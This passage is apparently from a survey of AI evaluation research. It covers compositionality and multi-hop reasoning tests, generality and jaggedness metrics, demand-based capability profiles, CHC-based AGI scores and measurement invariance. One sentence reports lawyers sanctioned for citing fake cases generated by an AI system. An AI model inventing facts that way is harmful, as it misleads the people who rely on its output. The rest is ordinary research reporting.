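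The score depends on how compactly the program describes the examples. A program that finds the rule needs a table of eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Each entry links one letter to four cells, so the table's size is 8 × 5 = 40. A program that just lists the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, so its table's size is 16 × 20 = 320. Every grid the program gets wrong adds 20.

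score = 100 × (320 − table size − 20 × errors) / 280

A perfect rule scores 100 and a plain list scores 0. A program that has the smallest possible table but gets three grids wrong scores 79.

| Cells that each letter decides | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 0 |
| A 2-by-2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 0 |
| A column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Four scattered cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

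Lack of programming skill can't easily explain the low scores. When Xu and colleagues described the scattered-cell rule in words, the four models they checked wrote a correct program at least 98 per cent of the time.

A model can follow a rule without stating it well, though. Qwen-Max saw half of the examples from the row version and answered every unseen input correctly, but its rule score was only 46.7. Across the four models that took both tests, the two scores were not significantly correlated. People can speak a language fluently without being able to state its grammar, so a poor rule score is not good evidence that a model fails to use the rule.

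### Two-step questions for the models of 2026

Many tests of the compositionality gap make the model answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning can split a two-step question into two easy ones, and the leading models usually do so. Tests that don't allow written reasoning may therefore greatly underestimate what a model can do when it is allowed.

Models need a lot of training to make even simple combinations of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a question in seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. None of the models trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and up to a trillion words or word fragments of text, reliably beat guessing, and only the largest reached about 50 per cent in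 the easiest condition.

The biggest commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which appear so often beside Andrew Johnson's name that connecting the two hardly requires a reasoning step.

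GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 per cent. Gemini's two-step score was 46 per cent before Greenblatt added the numbers 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more room to compute but no new information. These are plain success rates, so they also depend on how well the models know the facts. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent on a set that used better-known facts.

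GPT-6 Astra can take more steps. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked it which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The question identified the inventor as the man a certain capital's airport is named after. Subramani then described the capital more and more indirectly.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
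|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani did not ask the steps separately, so these figures don't measure the compositionality gap. But a model as capable as Astra would surely answer correctly if asked where Einstein was born, so the drop from 62 to 20 per cent probably comes from having to combine one more fact. The experiment was informal and used 24 questions, each asked at least 20 times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result, with Astra scoring much higher than earlier models on tasks that chain several look-ups together.

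### GPT-6 Astra's notes

ARC Prize found a different kind of evidence in how GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The model turned each game into written rules and invented its own shorthand for objects, positions and plans. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. In another game, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record where the player was, what it carried and which way it faced. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

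Astra also broke problems into parts when its harness let it run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes. It later added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

These notes look very much like analysis into parts. The shorthand separates what happens from what it happens to, just as the robot's language separates "twice" from "clap", and Astra reused it in new situations. In the standard harness, the notes are what the model carries forward from earlier in the game, so they probably affect how it plays. They may not contain everything it uses, since it scored much higher with the harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning. A tester could learn more by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the model's play changed to match.

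### Whose parts?

Duneau points out that compositionality is always relative to a choice of parts and rules, and the observer's choice may differ from the system's. The drumming robot might store its 12 phrases whole, treating "clap twice" as a single item, and analyse only the joining words. It would still answer all 300 commands correctly. The tester would discover this only by teaching it a new action, such as "click", and asking for "click twice".

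A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In the grid puzzle of Xu and colleagues, the rule is equally simple whether each letter determines a row or a column. But models receive the grid as lines of text, which keeps each row together and scatters each column across four lines. The lower scores for columns may partly reflect this difference, which a person looking at the grid would hardly notice.

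A system can also reach correct answers by a different method from the one a task seems to require. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models can answer a two-step question correctly without getting the separate steps right. Vegner and colleagues describe an example from animal research. Psychologists gave animals a pair of items and rewarded them for choosing another pair with the same relation, such as two matching shapes. Further experiments found that some of the animals were responding only to how varied the items were, although their success had seemed to show that they understood "same" and "different".

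Sometimes a better behavioural test shows that a system gets its correct answers by a different method than it seemed to use. Researchers trained a model on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it became excellent at predicting the next turn. When they forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes, because the street map it had learned included connections that don't exist.

### Telling inputs apart

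If a robot responds differently to "clap twice" and "clap thrice", it must be able to distinguish them. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out what such observations imply, using a partition theory that sorts all possible inputs into classes. Two inputs are in the same class if the system can't tell them apart, so its response can depend only on the class.

Suppose a robot can't distinguish "twice" from "thrice". It will respond the same way to "clap twice" and "clap thrice", so it will get at least one wrong. To do a task well, a system therefore has to distinguish every pair of inputs that need different answers.

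The converse doesn't hold, because a system can distinguish all its inputs without breaking them into parts. Mahran describes an echo test, which a system passes if the tester can't distinguish its output from the original input. A program that copies its input passes every time. It puts each of the robot's 300 commands in a class of its own, which is the finest division possible, but it doesn't relate "clap twice" to "clap". A robot that analyses every command perfectly could produce the same classes, so the classes alone don't show which of the two is under test. Asking for a paraphrase would be more useful, because a copier can't turn "clap twice after tap" into "tap and clap twice".

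The theory also implies that giving two inputs the same answer doesn't prove that a system can't tell them apart, because a system that sees fine distinctions can always respond as though it saw fewer. To conclude that it can't, the tester would have to assume that the system was cooperating. The result also depends on the tester's own perception, since a tester who confused "twice" with "thrice" would pass a robot that did the same.

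### What looking inside would add

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern in a system's responses, from representational systematicity, a property of the internal states that produce those responses. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with representations, but most tests measure behaviour. A system that fails even a well-designed test may lack structured representations, or it may have them and not use them, and we often can't tell which from its responses alone.

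Research on two-step questions shows how internal evidence can help. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that when researchers traced a successful answer, they found that the lower layers worked out the linking fact, such as France in the Eiffel Tower question, and the upper layers used it to find the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* adds that in many failures the lower layers had found the right link but the higher layers didn't use it. Larger models are better at finding the link but only a little better at the second step. A developer who wanted to close the compositionality gap would therefore work on the second step, but couldn't have learned this from the final answers alone.

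Finding a part inside a system doesn't prove that the system uses it. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers could read all the hidden quantities behind a task, yet the model did not use them and failed when they appeared in new combinations. A more convincing test is to change the internal representation and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some researchers have also reused components from a trained network in other contexts, with predictable results. Mahran notes that a probe can show that a model separates two inputs, but a probe that finds no difference may not show that the model merges them, because the probe itself may lose the difference.

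According to Willkomm and colleagues, the strongest evidence that a network breaks its inputs into parts would be a complete set of rules that is recovered from inside the network and predicts its responses. Researchers have so far recovered only the mechanisms for individual tasks, such as applying a single rule once.

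## Can a system's record predict how it will do on a new kind of task?

Without a full set of the rules a model follows internally, predicting how it will handle an unfamiliar task means relying on its past results. An average is a poor guide because it doesn't show which requests failed. An assistant that completed 91 per cent of its flight bookings might have failed on one request in eleven at random, or on every request that involved a missed connection. The general factor doesn't distinguish between these cases, so some researchers have looked for patterns in a single system's record.

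### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, begin by giving every task a difficulty. They then plot the share of tasks that a system solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's capability. Its generality depends on how far its successes are concentrated on the easier tasks:

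capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Here h is difficulty and ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at that difficulty. M also counts the successes, but weights each by its difficulty.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, so its capability is 5. Its successes have an average difficulty of 2.5, so M is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. System B solves half the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but its successes have an average difficulty of 5, so M is 5 × 5 = 25, the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2.

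Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1. The last column of the table uses that scale and adds two more systems.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to level 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Everything at level 0, falling evenly to nothing at level 10 | 5 | 2.9 | +0.8 |
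| D | Nothing up to level 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

(As printed, the rescaling formula takes the square root of a negative number for systems like A and C. The table assumes that the minus sign belongs outside the root.)

Someone who knows how difficult a new task is can predict with confidence whether A will solve it, but can only guess whether B will. Systems with high generality usually have a steeply falling curve, but real curves are often too irregular to have a meaningful slope, so the measure uses spread instead.

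Generality and predictability are slightly different, though. System D has the lowest possible generality, but anyone who has seen its record can predict its results as accurately as System A's.

### People, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of existing and new results, including these:

| Test | Who took it | What set the difficulty | Average rescaled generality |
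|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 |
| Distorted images | People, macaques, six neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | The group's own results | 0.74 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | The group's own results | 0.83 |

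About 13 per cent of the people who tried the mazes had negative generality, because they failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. They may have followed a strategy, such as staying near the middle, that suited only some mazes.

Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult letter series from the C-test and had high capability. But they were less general than most people because they failed on simple series with other kinds of pattern. In the image test, people were the most general group. People and macaques always got more than 60 per cent right on the easiest images, and none of the networks did.

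Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But when they analysed what appears to be the experiment in which 20 people and Q-learning earned similar rewards, Q-learning was more general than the people. All these results predate today's large language models.

The experiments showed little sign that greater capability comes at the cost of generality. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.32 for the letter series. It was 0.92 for the images, but the design of that experiment may have caused much of the correlation.

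### Rating what each question demands

A single scale from easy to hard can miss the pattern in a system's failures. System B's failures look random, but it might solve every algebra problem and no geometry problem. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) therefore rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

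The 18 scales run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or above. The language model GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five members of the team rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their disagreements. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

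To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 and gets 62 per cent of the questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

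The result is a profile that a tester can compare with the demands of a new question. In an example from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues (2025), a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability is only 2.

Profiles can also explain why a model's scores differ between tests that supposedly measure the same thing. A small DeepSeek reasoning model got 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, 61.8 per cent on the easier half of a set of olympiad problems and 13.3 per cent on the harder half. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively on those scales, while the harder olympiad problems require about 4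 and sometimes 5.

Across the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason at length improved their mathematics and logic, as expected, but also their ability to work out what people believe or want.

### Predictions for unseen tasks

Kearns predicted scores on held-out tasks by learning from thousands of other models. Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model, using only that model's results. The predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It estimates the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings.

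The predictors were judged partly by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score 0.5. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability.

Zhou and colleagues' predictor based on demand ratings scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they held out entire tasks, and 0.75 when they held out entire benchmarks. A version of Llama that they trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on held-out tasks. A simpler predictor based on the average meaning of the words scored 0.74 on held-out tasks.

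The advantage over the trained Llama is therefore small on this measure. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, calls it marginal and puts more weight on calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates. The average calibration error was 0.022 for the demand ratings and 0.075 for Llama. Calibration matters to someone deciding whether to trust an assistant with a booking, because a predicted 90 per cent chance of success is useful only if about nine in ten such bookings succeed.

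A record can therefore predict a good deal about a new kind of task, but less as the task becomes less familiar. At 0.75, if we pair a question the system failed with one it got right, the predictor ranks the failed question as the likelier success in one pair out of four. Even the held-out benchmarks consisted of text questions with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about long projects or work with other people. The set also has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models answered many of those correctly. Estimates of their highest abilities are therefore extrapolations, and a tester would need harder questions to profile the leading models of late 2026.

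*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same approach to jobs and points out another limit. The profiles describe a model alone, while employers use models with tools and memory. For instance, software that tracks objects can make up for a model's tendency to forget them. Other researchers have used the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions (*Scales++*, 2025) and to measure what systems tend to do as well as what they can do (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026).

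### How far apart are two tests?

Predictions get worse as tasks become less familiar, so it would help to measure how different a new task is from the old ones. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) proposes a way to do this. This AIQ is unrelated to Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

One way to compare two tests is to mix them in different proportions and retrain a program on each mixture. Suppose the program scores 90 per cent on handwritten digits alone and 70 per cent on pictures of clothing alone. If the tests don't interfere with each other, it should score 80 per cent on an equal mixture. If it scores only 60, the 20-point gap suggests that the tests require different things. The dissimilarity of the two tests is the sum of these gaps over all the mixtures.

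Pereyda and Holder measure a test's complexity by training many neural networks of different sizes and finding the smallest that reaches each level of performance. They place every test in a space where a test's distance from the origin is its complexity and the distance between two tests is their dissimilarity. A system's score on a test moves that test's point towards the origin, and the system's AIQ is the volume of the shape that the points and the origin enclose.

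With two completely different tests of complexity 4 and 3, the shape is a right-angled triangle with an area of 6. A system that scores 50 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second has an AIQ of 3. Adding a near-copy of either test hardly changes the area, which avoids the problem that duplicates cause in an average. But a system that scores zero on one of the two tests has an AIQ of zero, however well it does on the other, which seems too harsh for a measure of intelligence.

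Pereyda and Holder's six tests, four of image recognition and two of balancing a pole, are mostly trivial for modern systems. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that the measured dissimilarity depends on which programs the tester trains. Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models on mixtures of tasks, so they would have to measure dissimilarity with other systems and hope the results hold for the one they care about.

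### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that testers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They think testers need to make only the first assumption.

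In one example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains a robot only for handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that would cover all three and doesn't find it. But the first engineer knew about polo in advance, so the example doesn't show how to predict success at a fourth sport.

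Dhar and colleagues also argue that intelligence tests are poor predictors, because models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That is a fair warning about relying on one test, but it doesn't extend to benchmarks in general. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories, though it used fairly few models, and release dates affected the correlations, as they usually do.

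Their mathematics has more serious problems. They first define generality as average performance over tasks, which makes systems A and B equally general if every level of difficulty has the same number of tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average can't distinguish such systems, and switch to a measure based on spread. They credit this measure to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula for spread is different:

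spread² = ∫ (h − average difficulty of successes)² × ψ(h) dh

This formula penalises a system for solving a wide range of tasks. System A, which solves everything up to level 5, gets a generality of 0.31. A system that solves everything up to level 10 gets only 0.11, which is lower than system B's 0.15, although B fails half of those tasks. A specialist that solves only tasks between levels 9 and 10 gets 3.5. The original formula is the better choice for testers because it gives infinite generality to both system A and the system that solves everything up to level 10, and puts the specialist near the bottom.

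Dhar and colleagues also claim that when a system is tested on n tasks with m questions each, the error in estimating its performance on new tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But an earlier step in their proof includes an error term of about 1/√n that doesn't shrink as m grows, and the final formula omits it without justification. Suppose a system scores 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent on four task families. Its average is 60 per cent, but with only four families the standard error is about 15 points. Adding a million questions from the same four families would leave the standard error at about 15 points, while testing 16 families with a similar spread of scores would halve it.

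Their main point still holds despite these mistakes. A tester can measure how widely and reliably a system succeeds without deciding whether intelligence is a single real property. Legg and Hutter already define intelligence this way, so part of the disagreement is about words. The tester still has to choose which tasks to include and how to rate their difficulty.

### How uneven are current systems?

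According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), AI models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness. Another sign of it is that METR's time horizons differ greatly between domains.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index. For each test, they calculate how many human standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these results. A model that is equally far above the human average on every test scores 0, as does one that is equally far below.

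Their worked example uses a competition mathematics test (AIME 2025) and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| System | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Two tests are far too few to judge a model, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A system with perfect scores on both would still have an index of about 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.6 on the puzzles. People also perform unevenly, and if their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, a typical person's index would be about 0.4.

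The index also depends on the comparison group. The mathematics scores come from people skilled enough to enter a competition. Most adults would do very badly in it, so compared with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index to about 2.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares models with several groups of people on four separate scales. By summer 2026, models had passed every group on scientific knowledge and were close to skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), they had probably passed average people but not experts. Four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution, which shifts by months or years the dates when models overtake people.

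*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests that larger models may make fewer errors without becoming more even. It treats what a model knows as points scattered at random, with errors more likely in the gaps between them. Doubling the number of points halves the average gap, but the gaps remain just as unequal relative to one another. This result depends on the points being random, so it may not hold if developers aim their training at known weaknesses.

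*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied the causes of uneven performance in small networks trained on an artificial task, where the researchers knew every intermediate quantity the task required. The networks had learned some of these quantities better than others, which explained some but not all of their failures. Unevenness can also appear within one task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, or collapses once problems reach a certain complexity.

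Even a perfectly measured average can mislead users when a system does much better on some tasks than on others. Suppose an assistant completes 95 per cent of bookings and 40 per cent of refunds. It would score 84 per cent on a benchmark with four bookings for every refund, but only 51 per cent at a company that handles four refunds for every booking. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore recommends that developers report results for each category of task, so that users can weight them to match their own mix of tasks.

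### Who decides what is difficult?

How difficulty is rated can affect whether models that struggle with clocks look uneven. People find clocks easy, so a rating based on people makes the models' failures look strange. If difficulty were rated by the models' own results, reading a clock would count as a hard task, and failing it would not count against their generality. This may partly explain why groups rated by their own results, such as the orangutans and the video-game programs, had such high generality.

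The choice of difficulty rating can matter even when the ratings don't use the group's results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that identify species of iris, using two ratings of how hard each flower was to classify. With one rating, more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). With the other rating, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most general.

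The spacing of the levels affects capability too. Suppose a second rater kept all the tasks in the same order but rated the hardest tasks system A can solve at level 2 instead of level 5. A's capability would fall from 5 to 2, but its generality would remain perfect because it would still solve every task up to its limit and none beyond it. B would still solve half the tasks at every level and keep its capability of 5.

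Zhou and colleagues try to fix the spacing between their levels using the share of people who can answer a question at each level. As a rule of thumb, this is about one person in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They haven't checked these proportions for each scale. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it, far more than one person in 1,000. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to improve the calibration by translating the levels into success rates for the world population.

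Ratings that are wrong about people can still help predict what AI systems will do, and a tester can check this on held-out questions. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the predictions were about as good with DeepSeek-V3 and moderately worse with a much smaller Llama model.

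## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

Some researchers give AI systems tests modelled on psychologists' tests for people, and score the systems against a human standard. Readers who know roughly what an intelligence test measures in people may assume that it measures the same thing in machines.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Most of these efforts start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which summarises about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The model has three levels, with general intelligence, or g, at the top. Below g are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, visual processing, and reading and writing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as memory span or reading speed. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, count 17 broad abilities in a 2018 version of the model and put the typical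 correlation between these abilities at 0.60 to 0.65. Some psychologists use the model without the top level because they doubt that g exists.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the CHC model into a score for machines in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement and grouped the rest under ten headings worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

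The points under each heading are for narrower abilities. To test long-term memory, a tester might show the system a film and ask a week later what the main conflict was. The tester can check hearing by asking whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. To find out whether the system invents facts, the tester can ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train a system for the test, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

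| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project's official site still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original scores. These scores are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

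### How equal weights affect the total

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average, so a strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to its total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores together and taken the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would have made its total zero. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

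Equal weights also make the total depend on how psychologists divide cognition into abilities. Older versions of the CHC model treat memory storage and retrieval as one ability, and the 2018 version separates them. If those two were merged and the resulting nine abilities weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57.

At least 28 of the 100 points require images or sound. GPT-4 could process neither when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, so it could not have scored more than 72 however well it reasoned. A blind mathematician would also lose points for visual processing, but hardly anyone would consider them less intelligent for that.

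### DeepMind's comparison with people

Google DeepMind published a different framework in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attempts lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

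A tester would give the system a varied set of private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. If it does better than 620 out of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for attention. The ten percentiles together form the system's profile.

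Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail this standard, so a system that met it would be more consistently capable than most of the people in the sample. If the faculties correlate with one another at 0.6, roughly as the broad abilities in the CHC model do, only about one adult in eight is above the median on all ten.

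The published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues think existing tests are especially lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new ones.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. DeepMind's would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, although Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues admit that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rereading a long transcript hides a weakness when a system does it because it can't form memories. A system that remembers last week's film and one that looks it up may give an outside observer the same answer about it.

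### Measurement invariance

A test compares two groups fairly only if the same ability produces the same score in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A mathematics exam in English lacks it when some candidates can barely read English, because they will score lower than equally good mathematicians who read English well.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, express the idea with a formula much like the one for a general factor:

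X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score, ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, λ is the loading, α is the score at average ability and ε is random error. Full invariance requires the whole relationship between ability and score to be the same in both groups. A weaker form requires only the loadings to match.

In a digit recall test, a typical adult can repeat a list of about seven digits. Suppose the number of digits an adult recalls is 7 + 1.5ξ, where ξ is working memory in standard deviations above or below the average. An adult who recalls ten digits is then two standard deviations above average. A program that keeps the full text of a conversation can repeat 100 digits by copying them, which the formula would convert to 62 standard deviations above average. But the program would get the same score however well it could work with the digits, so the loading, which is 1.5 for adults,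 is zero for the program, and its score contains no information about that ability.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare such tests to a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They conclude that high scores on human tests are not strong evidence of human-like traits. Measurement invariance matters when someone uses a score to infer other things that would be true of a person, but not when they only report that a program repeated 100 digits or passed a law exam. For example, we expect a lawyer who has passed the bar exam not to invent cases, but a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

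### Evidence that scores mean different things

Researchers can check for invariance by giving a test to many people and many models and comparing the loadings. Much of this work uses personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers did not divide into the five traits found in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable, but they did not match the models' behaviour on practical tasks and sometimes indicated the opposite.

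These questionnaire failures are only indirect evidence about intelligence tests, because describing oneself differs from answering a question that has a right answer. For ability tests, researchers can check whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' chances of answering exam questions correctly with the share of people who did. The match was closest on a set of reading questions, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On some other sets, models gave the right answer a higher probability when the question was harder for people. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.5 between the difficulty people assigned to competition mathematics problems and models' accuracy on them.

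Questions that are hard for people therefore only partly overlap with those that are hard for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) adds that the match varies widely between subjects and tests, so a good match on one exam doesn't justify assuming a good match on another.

### Reddy's claim of incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, makes the much stronger claim that frameworks such as the CHC model are fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave CHC-style questions to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and scored each answer in two ways, by checking for an exact match with the expected answer and by having a language model judge whether the answer was right. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175.

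This is mostly evidence of a bad scoring rule. In Reddy's example, the expected answer is "Paris", and a model that replies with a full sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France gets zero because the rule requires an exact match. A person who answered the same way would also get zero.

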